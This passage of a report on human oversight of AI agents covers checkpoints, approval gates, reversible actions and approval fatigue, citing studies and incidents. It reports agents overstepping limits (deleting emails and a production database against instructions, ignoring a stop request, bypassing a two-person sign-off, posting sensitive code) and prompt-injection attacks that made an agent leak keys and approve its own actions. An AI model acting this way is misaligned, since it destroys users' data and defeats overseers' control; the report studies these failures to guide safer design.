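| None | 8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Three points before the experiment | 8 | 4.3 | 3 |
| Three points after the experiment | 6 | 5.1 | 3 |
| Every phase boundary | 7 | 4.9 | 3 |
| Six targeted points, before and after | 8 | 7.3 | 7 |
| Every stage | 10 | 5.2 | 5 |

Input at six targeted points produced the best papers. Early input made experiments feasible, for example by cutting one design from 240 combinations of conditions to 60. Later input made the papers' claims match their results. Late input alone often failed because it could not supply evidence missing from the experiment.

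One topic shows why the content of a check matters. Without human input, the system compared eight ways of testing a statistical model and recorded identical results for all of them. An automatic check accepted the numbers because the experiment had actually produced them. In the targeted version, the human guidance included the question of whether the methods gave different results at all, and the final paper contained a meaningful comparison.

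Liu and colleagues report acceptance rates of 87.5% for targeted input and 50% for input at every stage. The 87.5% excludes the two topics on which the targeted version produced no valid paper. Across all ten topics, targeted input led to seven acceptances and input at every stage led to five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 2.16-point gap in scores on the topics where both versions produced a paper is more convincing.

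Even so, the reason for the gap is unclear. Liu and colleagues say that approvals at unimportant stages "add noise without information". But by their account, the version with input at every stage received the same guidance at the six targeted points, and simply approving the other stages should not make a paper worse. Human fatigue doesn't explain the gap either, because the expert input was scripted and arrived at preset stages, as *Agon* (2026) notes. Some of the gap may be luck, because each version ran once per topic, and Liu and colleagues warn that one unlucky turn can determine how a run ends.

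The number of interventions is also uncertain. In one place, Liu and colleagues report 6 for the targeted version and 23 for input at every stage, but in another they report 19 and 29. By the second count, the targeted version saved much less human effort.

*PaperClaw* (2026), which describes a similar system, suggests that human input helps most when a run is going badly. A paper written with human feedback throughout and one written without any both scored 7.0, while an automatic run that stalled before producing results scored 3.0. These were individual papers on different topics, so they show little by themselves, but they suggest an easy rule for the company, which is to check whether the agent has produced usable results before reviewing how it presents them.

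### Checkpoints that the AI triggers

A team can let the AI request checkpoints instead of fixing every one in advance. Liu and colleagues' system has an optional mode that pauses when its estimated uncertainty is high. It pauses more often at stages where the researcher has frequently overruled it, and less often where she has usually approved.

The best evidence on such triggers comes from a setting with the roles reversed, where a person does the work and an AI decides when to interrupt. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised year of practice. As an officer fills in the patient's record, a language model reviews it in the background. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell signals advice the officer may ignore. A red alert opens a window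 that must be read and acknowledged before continuing, but the officer still makes the decision.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The officer thought he had a cold. A yellow message prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and through her stethoscope she heard a sign of a possible heart defect. A specialist later confirmed it.

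Penda needed several attempts to settle the timing of the alerts. An earlier version gave advice only when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. In the final version, the check runs each time the officer finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis. Penda also had to make the red alerts less sensitive to gaps in the patient's history, because people start to ignore alerts when there are too many.

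Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool in almost 40,000 real visits to 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half the officers in each clinic access to it. For the other half, the model ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts it would have raised. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, judged the records of 5,666 visits. The table shows how much less often officers with the tool made each kind of error:

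| Kind of error | First month | Following seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the later period, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. The reported figures imply that diagnostic errors still occurred in about 29% of visits, down from 35%, and treatment errors in about 50%, down from 57%.

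Staff training seems to have mattered. In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Officers with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as officers who never saw the alerts. Penda then had respected colleagues at each clinic coach the others, and told each officer how her rate of unresolved alerts compared with her peers'. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Officers with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts.

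The study doesn't isolate the effect of the coaching, because every officer with the tool received it. During the first month, Penda also made the software faster and adjusted the alerts, and officers gained experience. The study also can't separate the value of stopping from the value of the advice, because a red alert both makes the officer stop and gives advice.

The panel doctors judged written records, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. This difference could be due to chance.

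A later trial looked at patients' health more closely. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 Penda officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher.

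The trial could reliably detect only a halving of the failure rate, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Independent doctors again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool, and the typical consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. This time, nobody pushed the officers to use the advice. The experts considered 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of those cases and partly in another 57%, which suggests that forcing people to stop and look at a warning does not ensure that they act on it.

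Together, the two studies show that an AI-triggered checkpoint can improve the decisions people record in real work, but it is still uncertain whether patients get better as a result.

### Whether an agent knows when to ask

When the agent does the work, it has to recognise when it needs help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the data company Scale AI, tests this with tasks that contain hidden obstacles, such as missing information, ambiguous requests or contradictions. The obstacles appear only as the agent works, so it can't find them all by reading the instructions. For example, the agent might discover halfway through the customer records that the sales and accounts departments define "inactive" differently.

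The benchmark scores agents on two things. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that concern a real obstacle, and recall is the share of obstacles it asks about. The combined score, Ask-F1, is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five obstacles. An agent that asks ten questions and covers four of them has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.8, for a score of 0.53. If it asks a hundred questions and covers all five, its score falls to about 0.10. If it asks a single good question and guesses the rest, it scores 0.33. An agent therefore can't score well by asking about everything or almost nothing.

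Leading coding agents solved complex tasks when they had all the information, but did badly when some was missing or unclear. Some were confidently wrong and never noticed the gap. Others recognised their uncertainty but still made the error, or asked questions too broad to resolve it. After reinforcement learning that rewarded well-chosen questions, a fairly small model asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in areas outside its training.

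An agent that is confidently wrong will not ask for help, so the company shouldn't rely on the agent's questions alone. The agent can ask when the page of rules doesn't cover a case, but it should also stop after the first hundred records even if it has no questions.

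## Rules for actions that cannot be undone

A checkpoint limits the damage from an ordinary error, but it comes too late once the agent has emailed several hundred customers. An irreversible action needs a check beforehand, and the company has to decide how much time to allow for it.

### What a check is worth

Suppose the agent is about to delete a batch of customer records that has no backup. There is a 1% chance that the batch is wrong, and rebuilding the lost records would take eight hours, or 28,800 seconds. A reviewer who looks at the batch first catches half of such errors. On average, the check saves

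chance of error × share of errors caught × loss = 0.01 × 0.5 × 28,800 = 144 seconds

so it is worth doing if it takes less than about two and a half minutes. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why irreversible actions need their own rule. If the employee could undo the deletion in one minute, the same check by the same reviewer would save 0.3 seconds, less time than it takes to read the request.

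The calculation also omits the time lost when a reviewer blocks a correct deletion. Because it uses an average, it understates a loss that the company could not survive, such as losing the only copy of all its orders. As agents improve, the value of the check can rise or fall. If the chance of error falls to 0.1%, the check is worth only 14 seconds. But if the company then trusts the agent with data that would take 80 hours to rebuild, the value returns to 144 seconds.

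### An approval gate, step by step

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a working approval gate. Magentic-UI is a research prototype from Microsoft in which AI agents browse the web, run code and handle files while a person supervises them. Its gate works as follows:

1. An agent proposes an action, such as clicking a button on a web page.
2. The software looks up the label that the developer gave to that type of action. Uploading a file is "always irreversible", clicking a button is "maybe irreversible", and scrolling down a page is "never irreversible".
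3. An action that is never irreversible runs at once. If it is always irreversible, the software asks the user. If it is maybe irreversible, a separate language model judges whether the user needs to approve it.
4. The user answers yes or no, and the action runs only after a yes.

The middle class of actions exists because a click can open a menu or place an order. Users would soon give up on the system if they had to approve every click, and approving none could leave them with an unwanted purchase. Avoiding both problems depends largely on how well the model judges these cases, but none of the four evaluations in *Magentic-UI* measured its accuracy.

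In one of those evaluations, 12 people used the system for an hour on tasks such as ordering a pizza. Six thought the system didn't need their approval to add an item to the shopping cart, which they considered low-risk. Participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, and two preferred too many approval requests to too few. Four asked for a third answer besides yes and no. For the customer records, such an answer would let the employee approve most of a batch of deletions but hold back those for the client in the legal dispute.

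Mozannar and colleagues also tested the system against 24 attacks, such as fake update windows and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None succeeded with all the protections on. When the researchers switched the protections off, they found hidden instructions that made the agent send out private keys, and even log in to its own control page and approve its own actions. The test doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because the normal version also confined the agents to a sealed-off part of the computer and gave them a browser with no saved logins. But it does show that an approval gate doesn't work if the agent can approve its own actions.

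### When a destructive action looks harmless

A gate that sorts actions by type can misjudge what a particular action will do. It can miss a deletion that doesn't use one of the standard commands. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) gives examples for a rule on permanent deletion, including a file-search tool's option to delete whatever it finds and a single line of Python that removes a whole folder. A gate can also wrongly flag a deletion command that does no harm because it appears in a manual, or in a script that the agent is writing but not running. The paper reports that spelling out which cases count improved detection and reduced false alarms.

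Better lists can't solve the whole problem, because the text of a command may not show what it does. Suppose the agent asks to run a script called "tidy_records". The employee approves it because the name sounds harmless, but the script permanently deletes the record of every customer without a recent order. To judge the request, she would have to read the script and any other programs it starts.

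*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that avoids this problem by first running the command in a copy of the agent's workspace and recording what changes. A separate automated approver then reads a short report of the effects. If the approver accepts the changes, Caper keeps them. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason for the rejection, so that the agent can try something else.

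The researchers compared Caper with six existing systems that judge the text of the request and the command. On one set of test tasks, harmful outcomes occurred in 6.7% of cases with Caper and at least 14.8% with each of the others. On a second set, built to hide the harm inside the tools that a command runs, the rates were 7.8% with Caper and at least 35.3% with each of the others. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the safe versions of those tasks, so its lower rate of harm did not come from refusing everything.

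No people took part in this comparison, and Wu and colleagues designed the second set around the weakness that Caper addresses. The method can bring back deleted files by restoring the workspace, but it can't recall an email or reverse a command sent to another company's computers.

### Instructions and enforced rules

A company can require approval by writing "ask before you delete anything" in the agent's instructions or by enforcing the rule with an approval gate. The instruction works only if the agent still has it, applies it to the case at hand and follows it, while the gate works even if the agent does none of these things.

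*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes an example of the first kind. Its instructions require the agent to check with the user before actions that are destructive, hard to reverse or visible to others, and list examples of each. The stated reason is that an unwanted action can do far more harm than a pause. The main advantage of such an instruction over a fixed list is that it can cover cases no programmer anticipated.

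An incident in February 2026 shows how instructions can fail. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest which emails to archive or delete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted hundreds of emails anyway. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it didn't. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she had to run to the computer it was working on.

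Yue says the agent lost the instruction. A language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and when a long task fills that space, the software replaces earlier text with a summary, a process called compaction. She had used the same instruction for weeks on a test inbox, but that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the trial could not have revealed the fault. Her real inbox did trigger it. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but said afterwards that she might have missed one, so the cause is not certain. The agent apologised and stored a new rule to get explicit approval before acting, but this rule is also just an instruction that the software does not enforce.

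The second incident happened on Friday 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding agent Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a login problem and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token (a kind of password for software) that it found in an unrelated file. The volume turned out to hold the live customer database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups on the volume seemed to have gone too.

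The agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane presents this as a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the data, since a language model can write a plausible account of an action without access to what caused it. The sequence of events alone supports his conclusion that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

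Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the command. It adds that a person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same request directly to Railway's system did not. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a staff member tells another customer that a volume deleted in this way earlier, on 13 April, is gone for good.

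PocketOS was luckier, as Railway recovered its data, Tom's Hardware also reported. The deletion was therefore not strictly irreversible, but in the meantime the company had gone back to a three-month-old backup, and Crane had spent a day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. A company that classifies its agent's actions should therefore ask whether recovery is possible, how long it would take and who could do it.

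These two cases show that an instruction can fail with a capable model and a careful user. Neither Yue nor Crane had anything else in place to stop the deletion. The cases became famous because they went badly, so they don't show how often agents ignore such instructions.

### Confirmations that the agent can give itself

Some safeguards look enforced but leave the decision to the agent. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. The researchers counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run any command. They then sorted the tools by what happens before such an action:

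| What the tool does | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Runs with no confirmation and no warning label | The agent, or the program it runs in |
| Carries a warning label but still runs | The agent, or the program it runs in |
| Asks for a confirmation that the model can fill in itself | The agent, or the program it runs in |
| Refuses to run unless a person has answered | The person |

A tool of the third kind might require the agent to add "confirmed: yes" to its request. That may stop a careless program, but it won't stop an agent that has decided to delete the records, because the agent will add the words.

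An estimated 90% of the destructive tools had no confirmation step of their own (95% interval 82% to 95%). About 70% had no warning label either, and the other 20% had only the label. The split between these two groups is very uncertain, because the researchers' software missed most destructive tools and they had to estimate the rest from 40 collections that they listed in full. The figures also don't account for how often people use each tool. Many of the programs in which agents run ask the user before calling a tool, which makes the missing confirmation harmless. But the company has to check that the tool or the program asks for confirmation, since each may be designed to rely on the other.

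A rule that requires human approval fails if the agent has credentials that let it bypass the rule. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 documented incidents involving AI agents. In one, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was fixing a bug with access rights inherited from an engineer. It bypassed the two-person sign-off required for changes to the live system and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. From all the incidents, Wang and colleagues conclude that what a person can see, stop or undo depends on how a company sets up the agent, as well as on the model. Public incident collections favour dramatic cases, but this conclusion doesn't depend on how common each kind of failure is.

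### How often agents exceed their authority

To measure overreach directly, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond a user's request and developed them into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions the instruction does not cover. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent may read the forum, but posting there from the user's account is overreach. In one run, the agent published sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the correct fix.

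The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The software did not block agents from exceeding their authority, and a simulated user answered questions if the agent asked. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one set-up of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. A language model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97% of its verdicts on authority.

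The 19.2% figure is not the rate to expect in an ordinary office. The tasks come from situations in which agents are known to have overstepped, which raises the rate, but the judge counted only actions listed in advance, so it missed any other overreach. The figure is also not a rate of irreversible damage, because many of the actions were harmless or easy to reverse.

The comparisons within the benchmark are more useful for writing rules:

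- In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy, and in 20.8% when it would not. The difference was not significant, so a company can't count on an agent to be much more careful when more is at stake.
- More reasoning effort made no difference overall (19.1% with high effort, 19.3% with low).
- Everyday pressures led to more overreach than planted malicious instructions did (23.5% and 17.6% in matched tasks). Defences against attackers will therefore miss much of the problem.
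- Among runs in which the agent finished its task, 19.1% included overreach. An employee who checks only whether the work is done will not notice it.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is only an association, because agents chose when to ask and may have asked more often in tasks where the limits were easier to see. The simulated user also refused every proposal that went too far, which a busy employee might not do. An agent that asks one question may still overstep later without asking another.

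Agents can also fail by asking too often. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had handled delegated work, and found 6,623 instances. In 276 of them, the agent had taken a consequential step without asking, and in 81 it had asked for permission or input it didn't need.

The post counts don't show that agents fail to ask three times as often as they ask needlessly, because people are more likely to post about a lost database than about an unnecessary dialog box. Mittal and colleagues warn against using the counts to measure how common a failure is. In their survey of 73 experienced users, the number of posts about a failure had no relation to how many participants had experienced it.

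The survey does give a reason to treat needless asking and failing to ask differently. Participants rated needless asking 1.9 out of 5 for seriousness, among the lowest of the 23 kinds of failure. They considered failing to ask more serious and also hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, but the result fits the arithmetic at the start of this section, where failing to ask can waste a day, compared with a few seconds for a needless question.

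The participants also described how they would prevent another failure, most often (36%) by changing the agent's instructions. People who had only imagined a failure favored changing the agent's permissions more than people who had experienced one. People with real work to finish may choose to rewrite instructions because it is quicker, but this leaves them with the kind of rule that failed for Yue and Crane.

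### Making actions reversible

The company can often avoid choosing between trusting the agent and questioning it by making the action reversible. Within days of the PocketOS incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced that volumes deleted by a program would also stay recoverable for 48 hours. The agent can still delete a volume when it should, without anyone's approval.

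The earlier example can show what an undo is worth. Suppose restoring the wrongly deleted records takes ten minutes, and someone notices nine in ten errors before the time to undo them runs out. The remaining errors still cost eight hours each. These numbers are again illustrative:

| Protection | Average loss per batch |
|---|---|
| None | 288 seconds |
| Approval that catches half of errors | 144 seconds, plus the reviewer's time |
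| Undo | 34 seconds |
| Approval and undo | 17 seconds, plus the reviewer's time |

Undo reduces the loss more than approval does here. Adding approval to undo saves only another 17 seconds per batch, and few reviews are that quick. This result depends on people noticing errors in time. If they noticed fewer than about half, approval would reduce the loss more, though it would still use the reviewer's time. People notice within minutes when a deletion breaks a booking system, but the company may not notice that a customer's record is missing until she calls a year later. The company should therefore base the delay before a deletion becomes permanent on how long such errors usually take to surface.

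Backups give more time if the agent can't delete them too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking whether any account the agent can use can delete both the data and its backups. If so, the company should separate those powers before working on better instructions. In the book's test, the agent's ordinary account tries the deletion and the system must block it, while the account with higher authority must succeed.

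Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do. PocketOS had created its token to manage web addresses, but the token could also delete databases. Crane complains that Railway offered no way to restrict it. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, such as ones limited to a single project, but concedes that the website didn't make clear which one to choose. If the token had been limited to the staging environment, the agent's wrong guess about what it was deleting would not have harmed the live data.

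Trial runs show the effects of an action before it becomes final. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for an agent that responds to cyberattacks, combines trial runs with human approval. The agent first tests each response on a simulated copy of the network, which can reveal, for example, that the response would cut off a server everyone needs. It can take reversible steps, such as isolating an email, on its own, but needs a person's authorisation for permanent ones, such as wiping data. It must also write a script to reverse each action it proposes, so that an analyst can undo the action with one click.

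None of this work experimentally compares reversible actions with human approval. Caper comes closest. It combined a trial run with the ability to undo actions, and had fewer harmful outcomes than systems that judged only the text. But an automated approver made every decision, and the test doesn't separate the benefit of seeing an action's effects from the benefit of being able to reverse them. The evidence for reversibility therefore comes mainly from how the failures happened. For example, a 48-hour delay would have let PocketOS recover its data without anyone having to predict what the agent would do.

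Some actions can't be undone. A payment may be recoverable only if the recipient cooperates, and a customer who has read another customer's invoice can't forget it. Approval is still necessary for these actions, and approval fatigue is less of a problem if the software requires approval only for them.

The company could let the agent correct phone numbers in customer records freely as long as the software keeps the old values. If the agent merged two records, the software would keep both originals. If it deleted a customer, the software would only hide the record for a year, and the agent's account would have no access to the backups. The agent could write emails but have no permission to send them, and a named person would check the text and the list of recipients before releasing the first ten. If the agent then lost its instructions halfway through, as Yue's did, it might write unwanted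 drafts but could not send them.

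## How well people decide when asked to approve

An approval gate stops only the mistakes the reviewer notices. In the earlier example of a deletion without a backup, the reviewer caught half of the wrong batches, so each check saved an average of 144 seconds. If she caught only one in ten, each check would save an average of 29 seconds, about as long as it takes to read a detailed request.

### Two rates for one gate

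Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, judge approvers by two figures:

unsafe approval rate = unsafe requests approved / all unsafe requests

legitimate approval rate = legitimate requests approved / all legitimate requests

A good approver keeps the first low and the second high. As with misses and false alarms, either one alone is easy to perfect without reading anything. Suppose the agent sends the employee 100 requests, and 5 of them would do something she doesn't want:

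| Approver | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% (5 of 5) | 100% (95 of 95) | 95 |
| Rejects everything | 0% (0 of 5) | 0% (0 of 95) | 5 |
| Reads every request | 20% (1 of 5) | 95% (90 of 95) | 94 |

The number of correct decisions is also a poor measure of performance when unsafe requests are rare. Here, the person who approves everything makes more correct decisions than the person who reads the requests, but also lets through four more unsafe actions.

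### Rules that people write beforehand

A company could try to depend less on the approver's attention by having people decide in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with two alternatives. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assistant's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

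The three groups worked as follows:

- Case-by-case approval: participants allowed or denied every action.
- Automated review: a language model let eight actions run and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- Written rules: before the day began, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, namely spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

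| | Case-by-case approval | Automated review | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests per participant | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the share of overreach blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower under the written rules than under case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than under automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead in every group.

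Participants rarely used their rules to decide on actions in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions the group faced, 199 came to participants as requests, and they approved 133 of these. Another 15 ran under "allow" rules, so participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

An "ask" rule produces the same request that the case-by-case group saw, so the "ask" rules alone don't explain why the rule-writers did worse. The rule-writers approved 67% of the requests they saw, while the case-by-case group approved 40% of the overreach. At the case-by-case group's rate, about 39% of the rule-writers' overreach would have run, but 60% did. The rule-writers also had the highest approval rate of the three groups for each of the seven actions. Participants who had chosen "never" for an action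 didn't receive requests for it, so those who did may have been more permissive. That can't explain the gap in total overreach, because the total includes the actions that "never" rules blocked. Yan's data don't show the cause. One possibility is that writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

Some of the approved overreach was probably welcome. In the case-by-case group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, which nobody had asked it to do. But people also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the day began, participants said how they wanted the assistant to handle several kinds of action. Participants in the written-rules group later received 56 requests for kinds of overreach to which they had answered "never", and they approved 24 of those requests.

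The experiment doesn't show that explicit rules weaken protection, because the groups also differed in when people decided, how much each decision covered and how many requests they saw. Yan recruited 19 of the 35 rule-writers later, without random assignment, but the gap between rule-writers and people who approved case by case was slightly larger (25.0 points) among participants assigned at random. The experiment also provides little evidence about automated review, because the reviewer left the decision on every overreach action to the participant.

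The study shows that an "ask" rule stops overreach only when the person asked refuses it. "Never" rules blocked all the overreach they covered, along with 11 necessary actions. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing else, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants had to set a rule for a whole category without knowing what the assistant would try. The company with the customer records knows the job better than they did, so it can rule out emails to customers before the agent starts. It should not judge the set-up by how much control the employee feels, because participants in all three groups reported similarly high levels of control.

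### What the approver sees

Participants could judge a lounge pass from its description, but other requests look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to go through supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that it breaks their rule.

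To find out what an approver needs to see, Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the request screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
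| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the auditor example, the summary would state that the agent had built the attachment from the full invoices and was about to send it to the auditor. It would not state whether this broke the rule, because that was for the approver to judge.

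Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. The last step changed only how the information was arranged, since both screens contained the same facts. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower with the summary, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the summary may have had no effect. With each screen, people approved 7 of the 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps.

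The small fall in legitimate approvals matters more in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of all requests are unsafe. If 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and the rates stayed the same, replacing the short description with the summary would stop about 3 more unsafe actions. It would also block about 58 more legitimate ones and add nearly five hours of reading. A company might accept that for payments but not for corrections to phone numbers. The rates might also get worse, because people tend to be less attentive when almost every request is harmless.

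### Approval fatigue

The largest test of how attention declines is a study of 1,053 paid testers, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask its user to approve each command. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

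Most testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few requests, and fatigue made the result worse. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. People who got through 50 requests may also have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic was comparing the testers with its own automated reviewer, and it doesn't report how many legitimate requests they approved.

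In real use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests, up from the 93% reported earlier in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. These figures alone are weak evidence of how well users decide, because 97% would be the right approval rate if 97% of the requests were fine. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command, though plans may also need correcting more often.

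*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77% said they look more closely when the risk is higher, as with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

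Of the 16 users of AI agents in *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), only three said they read requests carefully, and 13 said they click "always allow" just to make the requests go away. The sample is small, but their answers point to a further risk from fatigue, because clicking "always allow" approves every later use of the same tool as well as the current request.

Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or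 worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% versus 43%). This difference remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they heard of and how many requests they approved. Telling people about accidents at other companies is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them read requests more carefully.

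People may also relax as they get used to an agent's work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined reviews of proposed changes to software projects during 2025. Reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' changes in January and 41.7% in July. Over roughly the same period, their approval rate for changes written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1%, so they had not become more lenient in general. But coding agents improved during 2025, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved.

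In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents that had damaged or leaked files, or could have. The way users approved actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do, as with the script called "tidy_records". The reports show that fatigue can lead to damage, but they can't show how often it does.

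### Asking less often

Requiring approval more often can give less protection if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues this with two hypothetical approval gates. At the first, the reviewer gets five requests and answers each carefully. At the second, the reviewer gets hundreds, and by the three-hundredth approves a malicious action without reading it.

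Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions and 3 of them, at random points, are harmful. If the employee rejects 17% of harmful requests among the first 50 and 5% after that, she stops an average of 0.21 harmful actions. Suppose instead that software shows her only the 20 riskiest actions, including 2 of the 3 harmful ones, and lets the rest run. At the 17% rate, she stops 0.34 on average. By this arithmetic, this stops more harmful actions than showing her everything if the software picks out more than about two in five of them.

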